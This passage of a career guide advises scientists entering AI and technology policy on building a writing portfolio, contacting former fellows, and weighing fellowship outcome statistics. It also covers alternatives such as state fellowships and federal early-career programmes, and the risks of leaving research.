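An applicant cannot show employers private memos, so she needs some public writing too. Brundage (2024) calls written output the currency of AI policy careers. He advises people to read widely but have a niche, a topic they were the first or the best to tackle. In TechCongress' *How Can Engineers Break Into Tech Policy?*, Emmy Ly, a security engineer who was a communications intern there, recommends a subject narrow enough to act on but broad enough to stay relevant. "AI in medicine" is probably too broad for a first subject, but "how hospitals should test AI before they use it" would work well.

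Specialising can help a newcomer get noticed. Chilson argues that in AI, many people have broad opinions but few have studied one issue closely. AI also changes so fast that a capable newcomer can become a leading expert on some part of it fairly quickly. But specialising is a risk in a congressional office, where staffers cover many subjects. One policy graduate in the Harvard study said the policy world "tends to reward generalists but puts specialists in a box". A specialist can broaden out once she has a job.

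A scientist can start with something shorter than a major report. Brundage suggests reviewing a book, summarising a conference or commenting on a recent paper. Short pieces bring feedback sooner and are easier to publish while people still care about the subject. The Journal of Science Policy and Governance, which early-career researchers run for their peers, has published work ranging from 1,500-word opinion pieces to 35-page technology assessments, according to the Policy Studies Organization (2021).

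A scientist can also start a personal newsletter. ChinaTalk's *Start a Substack* argues that established policy outlets make writers' prose bland and leave out the technical depth that officials need, and that many think tank reports get fewer than 50 downloads. ChinaTalk is itself a newsletter, so it isn't neutral, and a piece in an established outlet still shows that an editor thought it was worth publishing.

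Scientists can also comment on proposed rules, though few think to. Federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments from anyone, often for 30 to 60 days, before they adopt it. The agency has to address significant points when it issues the final rule. A good comment might take a single provision, explain what would go wrong in practice and offer better wording. For example, a chip engineer could show that a proposed export limit would cover ordinary gaming hardware. Her comment becomes a public document that she can send to employers, and meeting the deadline gives her practice at working to the government's timetable.

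Parsons (2026) recalls in *A Career in Technology Policy* that employers often knew his writing before they met him. He says few of them expect an applicant to share all their positions, and that anyone who writes at length about a policy area without being paid will almost certainly stand out. Congressional offices are partisan and may care more about an applicant's opinions, so a scientist who hopes to work in one should probably avoid mocking politicians online.

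A writing sample should resemble the writing the job involves. Jarom Gordon of the Horizon Institute for Public Service recommends spending serious time on one or two good pieces. A policy brief suits a think tank, while a congressional office may prefer a well-written constituent letter over a ten-page research paper. Almost every policy employer will accept a memo.

### Finding and using contacts

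Current and former fellows are the most useful people for a fellowship applicant to contact. They have been through the selection process, they know what the work is like, and some review applications. All the fellows the MIT Communication Lab interviewed for its guide said support from earlier fellows was their most important resource when applying. The Lab adds that most fellows respond generously, even to a stranger's email.

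A scientist writing for Rutgers University met some AAAS fellows after a careers panel, exchanged business cards and emailed one a few weeks later. That began a year of conversations about science policy, and the scientist later became a policy fellow at the National Academies in Washington. Without such a meeting to mention, an applicant can look for fellows who share her university, home state or research field. She can also write to the author of a study she found useful, as Penn in Washington suggests. Its formula for the email is to say who you are, what you want to know and when you can meet. An invented example:

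> Dear Dr Rao, I am finishing a PhD in machine learning and plan to apply for STPF next autumn. I saw that you worked at the VA last year after a PhD in statistics. Could you spare 20 minutes in the next two weeks to tell me how your office used your technical background? I am free on Tuesday and Thursday afternoons.

She should read the fellow's online profile before the call and prepare a few questions that it doesn't answer. She might ask which parts of the fellow's research came up in interviews, what the fellow had to learn to meet the office's needs, and what the fellow would change about their own application. Gordon thinks the most important question may be who else she should talk to. If the fellow offers an introduction, she should take it up promptly. George Washington University's *Networking Meetings* (2023) recommends sending a thank-you email within 24 hours. Writing again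 a few months later to say what she did with the advice gives the fellow a reason to remember her when a job comes up.

Officials and congressional staff have less time than fellows, so requests to meet them should be more specific. *Effectively communicating with DC policymakers* recommends sending a short memo with the request, so that the meeting can focus on questions and next steps. A scientist who wants career advice should not disguise the request as one for a policy meeting. Ly also suggests talking to people across party lines, and says some of her most useful conversations were with people whose backgrounds were very different from hers.

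Many scientists dislike networking because it feels like asking for favours, but it is part of policy work. Moss says that an official who goes into a meeting without knowing what the others think has already lost, because everyone else has settled their positions beforehand. A scientist who learns to call strangers and listen to them is practising how to find out those positions before the meeting.

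Fellows can describe how they got in, but they may not know why. Unsuccessful applicants may have made just as many calls, and the MIT guide doesn't compare them with fellows. An applicant may therefore benefit from speaking to someone who was turned down, who may know of a mistake that the successful fellows never made. For advice on communicating with Congress, a guide from American University has a broader basis. It draws on interviews with 22 members of Congress and 20 staff from both parties, a survey of more than 600 scientists and a review of hundreds of scholarly works, but this research didn't examine fellowship selection.

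## What happens afterwards, and what if no fellowship comes through?

A policy fellowship usually lasts a year, and then the fellow needs another job. Some host offices hire their fellows into regular staff posts, a step called conversion. Other offices can't afford to, and some fellows want to leave. The programmes publish encouraging figures about what their alumni do next, but they don't all count the same things.

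### What the programmes count

TechCongress uses the narrowest measure, counting only fellows who become full-time congressional staff. Its *From Fellows to Staffers* reports that 35 of the 130 fellows it had placed by the end of 2025 (27%) had done so. The five who made the move that year include a policy adviser to Senator Cynthia Lummis and a House Foreign Affairs Committee staffer who covers technology exports. The 27% excludes fellows who took policy jobs elsewhere, such as working on AI at a federal agency.

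The Horizon Institute for Public Service counts many more kinds of job. Over 90% of its alumni have moved to full-time roles in policy and government, according to the call for applicants on Binghamton University's careers site. Horizon doesn't say there how many alumni it counted, or how long after the fellowship it counted them. In early 2026, it said in *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* that it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022. Some of them were probably still serving, so the 90% figure is likely based on fewer than 100 people.

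AAAS has far more alumni but says less about their jobs. It counts 4,152 STPF alumni on its alumni site and 4,645 in its *Program History*. The alumni site reports that 76% continued to advocate for specific policy and 84% translate scientific content to address complex problems. A professor who writes to her senator once a year about climate research could belong to both groups, so these figures don't show how many alumni work in policy. The site doesn't give the number of respondents.

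In about 2006, Physics Today's *Congressional fellows bridge science and policy* reported that roughly a third of all congressional fellows had stayed in policy, a third had returned to academia and a third had done something else. Washington has many more technology policy jobs now than it did then.

The definition of success can change the result greatly, even within one programme. The California Council on Science and Technology (CCST) has run a fellowship for PhD scientists in state government since 2009. Laura Taylor, a biologist who wrote about the programme in about 2018, reported that state offices hired more than half of its early fellows within a year of their finishing. *15 Years of California's Science & Technology Policy Fellowship* (Alberts and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2024, 36% of alumni worked in state government and another 48% had related jobs in Sacramento, the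 state capital. CCST could therefore report a success rate of 36% or 84% for the same people. Differences in what they count may also explain most of the gap between TechCongress's 27% and Horizon's 90%.

None of these figures compares fellows with similar applicants who were turned down. Selection committees choose people who want policy careers and already have a good chance of getting one. A 90% success rate would be weak evidence that the fellowship helps if 80% of rejected finalists also ended up in policy, but much stronger evidence if only 30% did.

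*Outcomes of the NCI cancer prevention fellowship program* makes such a comparison, using a survey of 189 alumni of a US cancer research fellowship and 52 people who reached the interview stage but did not take part, most of them probably because they had no offer. The comparison is imperfect because some alumni started the fellowship in 1987 and have had much longer to build a career than the non-participants, nearly all of whom finished their postdocs in 2010 or later.

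Evaluations of the policy programmes don't settle the matter either. David Shorr, a consultant, interviewed ten TechCongress fellows and seven supervisors for a 2018 evaluation, but wrote that he was not "probing for weakness in the way that a typical evaluation would". USAID's *Final Monitoring, Evaluation, and Performance Report* covers 133 STPF fellows at the US foreign aid agency between 2018 and 2022. The contractor that employed the fellows wrote it, and reported that USAID hired "a number of" them directly, without saying how many. No independent study of where STPF fellows end up appears to be public.

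An applicant can get a more useful answer by asking a programme how many fellows in its last two classes had a job on the day the fellowship ended, and who employs them now.

### How some fellows moved on

Individual accounts give more detail about what the change is like, although programmes and magazines tend to feature people for whom it went well. Tara Schwetz was a fellow at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 2012 to 2014 and later became one of its deputy directors. She told AAAS that she had benefited greatly from the fellowship and from the fellows she went on to recruit.

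Whether an office hires its fellow depends on its budget as well as on the fellow's work. One USAID fellow said the placement had become a more permanent job. Another was "99.9% sure" that the office lacked the money, but had not yet asked the mentor. A third wanted AAAS to do more to prepare fellows for their next job. A fellow should probably ask about a permanent post by the middle of the year, while there is still time to look elsewhere. Even a permanent post may not last, since the Trump administration dismantled USAID in 2025.

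Andrew Mara left government for a research organisation. He was a fellow at the Department of Defense from 2008 to 2010 and later led a 200-person national security department at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. He says the fellowship taught him to apply academic research skills to real security problems.

Laura Berzak Hopkins, a plasma physicist, worked for a House committee and a senator, then returned to research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. She told Physics Today (*Science fellows find policy a perfect fit*) that in politics "everything has to be some form of compromise". Ashley White, a materials scientist, followed a year in Senator Al Franken's office with a second fellowship at the National Science Foundation. She still intended to return to academia, and said she now understood better how government policy affects universities.

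Steph Guerra worked for seven organisations in her first two years after leaving the laboratory, in fellowships, volunteer positions and part-time jobs. In *Finding Your Science Policy Path* (2020), she says the uncertainty was the hardest part, because until then she had gone straight from high school to college to graduate school.

The TechCongress fellows Shorr interviewed had more trouble with the work itself. One said he had probably created more work for his colleagues at first, because they had to fix what he did. Nobody had time to teach him, so he learned by watching. Some fellows worked in offices where people competed for credit. Seven of the ten had worked on letters from members of Congress to agencies or companies. Only two had worked on bills, so a scientist who expects to write a law in her first year in Congress will probably be disappointed.

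### Getting in without a major fellowship

Most applicants don't get a fellowship, and many jobs don't require one. Think tanks are a good place for a PhD to apply directly because they do research and value technical knowledge. They tend to hire for a particular subject when they have money to study it, so an applicant needs expertise in that subject and must show that she can write about it for officials. A strong publication record in a neighbouring field is unlikely to be enough. Having met someone on the team also helps, because that person may know about a grant before the job appears.

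A scientist who isn't ready to apply can do a smaller project first. Horizon's Career Accelerator runs online from September to May, and applications for the 2026-27 round closed on 21 June. According to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator* (2026), it suits graduate students and professors who want to do policy projects alongside their research and explore an affiliation with a Washington organisation. It also supports mid-career people who need money and contacts during a career move lasting three to 12 months. Horizon expected to run two Accelerator rounds and at least three or four rounds of career workshops in 2026, according to its advertisement for a programme director.

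The Mirzayan fellowship has traditionally brought graduate students and recent graduates to Washington for about 12 weeks at the National Academies, which advise the government on science. It can fit between a thesis and a postdoc, but fellows probably won't have time to see a policy project through. Applicants should check that it is still running before planning around it.

State fellowships last longer and get less attention. CCST offers up to 15 places a year to PhD scientists, who get a month of training and then work for the California legislature, state agencies or the governor's office. Nearly half its fellows have come from outside California. Alberts and colleagues say the programme does not get an overwhelming number of applications, so a good candidate may have better odds there than in Washington.

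CCST has also changed how it selects fellows. In its early years, it looked at publications and how well applicants could defend their research. This brought in excellent scientists, but some struggled to adjust to the legislature, where they had to work fast with little information. CCST now judges applicants on leadership potential, communication and collaboration, commitment to the mission, ability to benefit from the fellowship, and scientific ability, in that order.

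The fellows seem to be useful once they arrive. In a survey of 67 former fellows, 89% said their offices had changed course after they pointed out a technical mistake, though they may overestimate their own influence. The main drawback of a state fellowship is that most of a fellow's contacts will be in the state capital, which is a problem only if she wants to move to Washington later.

A policy master's degree is the most expensive alternative. Two years' tuition at the leading programmes costs between $62,000 and $132,000 before financial aid, and a full-time student also gives up two years' pay. Someone with a PhD already has an advanced degree. She usually lacks knowledge of government and contacts who know her work, but she can get both in a paid job. The degree makes more sense for a scientist who wants to change subjects, say from chemistry to trade policy, or who can study part-time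 while working in Washington. Anyone else is probably better off trying at least one round of fellowship and job applications first.

### Applying for federal jobs

For decades, the Presidential Management Fellows programme was a well-known way into government for people with new advanced degrees. It placed a few hundred people a year in agencies for two years, according to the Office of Senator Kim's *PMF Bill One Pager* (2025), and many later became senior officials. President Trump ordered its end on 19 February 2025. Fortune's *Young people say they feel crushed* (2025) reports that agencies dismissed hundreds of fellows or put them on leave. That August, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, issued the final rule ending the programme, according to a memo by Jennifer Ackerman (2025) at the Interior Department. Older career guides may still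 recommend it.

Nothing has exactly replaced the Presidential Management Fellows programme. It was one part of Pathways, the government's main programme for recruiting early-career workers, and the president's order kept the other two parts, for interns and recent graduates, according to FedManager's *Programs to Develop and Attract Federal Talent Cut*. In December 2025 OPM launched the US Tech Force, which hires early-career technologists for two years. MeriTalk's *OPM launches US Tech Force to recruit early career talent* gives expected salaries of $150,000 to $200,000, more than most policy fellowships pay. But the fellows programme took people from many disciplines, while Tech Force recruits engineers, and much of the work is likely to be building and modernising government systems. It would suit a computer scientist who wants to see how an agency runs, though an ecologist would probably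 have to look elsewhere.

Tech Force has also been slow to hire. OPM had hired about 200 people by May 2026, but only ten had started work. About 500 had started by November, half the goal for the first group, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). It's safer for an applicant to keep her current job until she has a start date.

Tech Force jobs are temporary. A House bill would give federal technology fellows a faster path to permanent jobs, but it was new in November 2026 and may never pass (Newhouse, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*, 2026). People who want permanent work can use OPM's Early Career Talent Network to express interest in jobs at several agencies at once, in a wider range of fields. In August 2026, OPM also set a goal for early-career workers to make up at least 33% of new hires from outside government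 (Newhouse, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*, 2026). That goal may help new PhDs but does little for a scientist with 15 years of experience.

### The risks of moving

Federal science jobs are much less secure than when most current advice was written. Science agencies lost nearly 118,000 employees between September 2024 and February 2026, according to a study by the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service reported in Government Executive (2026). More than 10,000 people with doctorates in science, technology, engineering, mathematics or health left federal jobs in 2025. At 14 research-heavy agencies, 11 people with such doctorates left for every one who joined, according to an analysis by the journal Science reported in The Daily Beast's *US government hit by exodus of STEM PhDs under Trump*.

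Some of those who left will have retired, but others, who already know how an agency works, are probably applying to the same think tanks and state governments as scientists new to policy. New staff are also easier to dismiss. Many Presidential Management Fellows lost their jobs before the programme ended, when agencies fired large numbers of employees still on probation. A fellow who converts to an agency job therefore has good reason to keep up with her contacts outside it.

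A congressional staffer whose boss loses an election or retires has to find another job, usually with the same party, and committee staff can lose their jobs when control of the chamber changes. A fellow who hopes to stay should check when a member is next up for reelection and how close the last race was before choosing an office.

The pay cut can last longer than the fellowship. At an AI company, a machine learning researcher could earn several times TechCongress's $78,000 rate. She may be happy to give that up for a year, but most policy jobs she could take afterwards also pay much less than industry. She should work out whether she could live on a policy salary for five years, especially if she has debts or children.

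Leaving research is riskier for a postdoc than for a tenured professor, who can often take a year's leave and come back to the same job. A postdoc usually doesn't have that option, and a year without papers may count against her when she applies for faculty posts. In a field that moves as fast as machine learning, her technical knowledge also goes out of date. If she might want to return, she should submit her unfinished papers before she leaves and agree with her collaborators on who will answer the reviewers, because she is unlikely to have time once Congress is in session.
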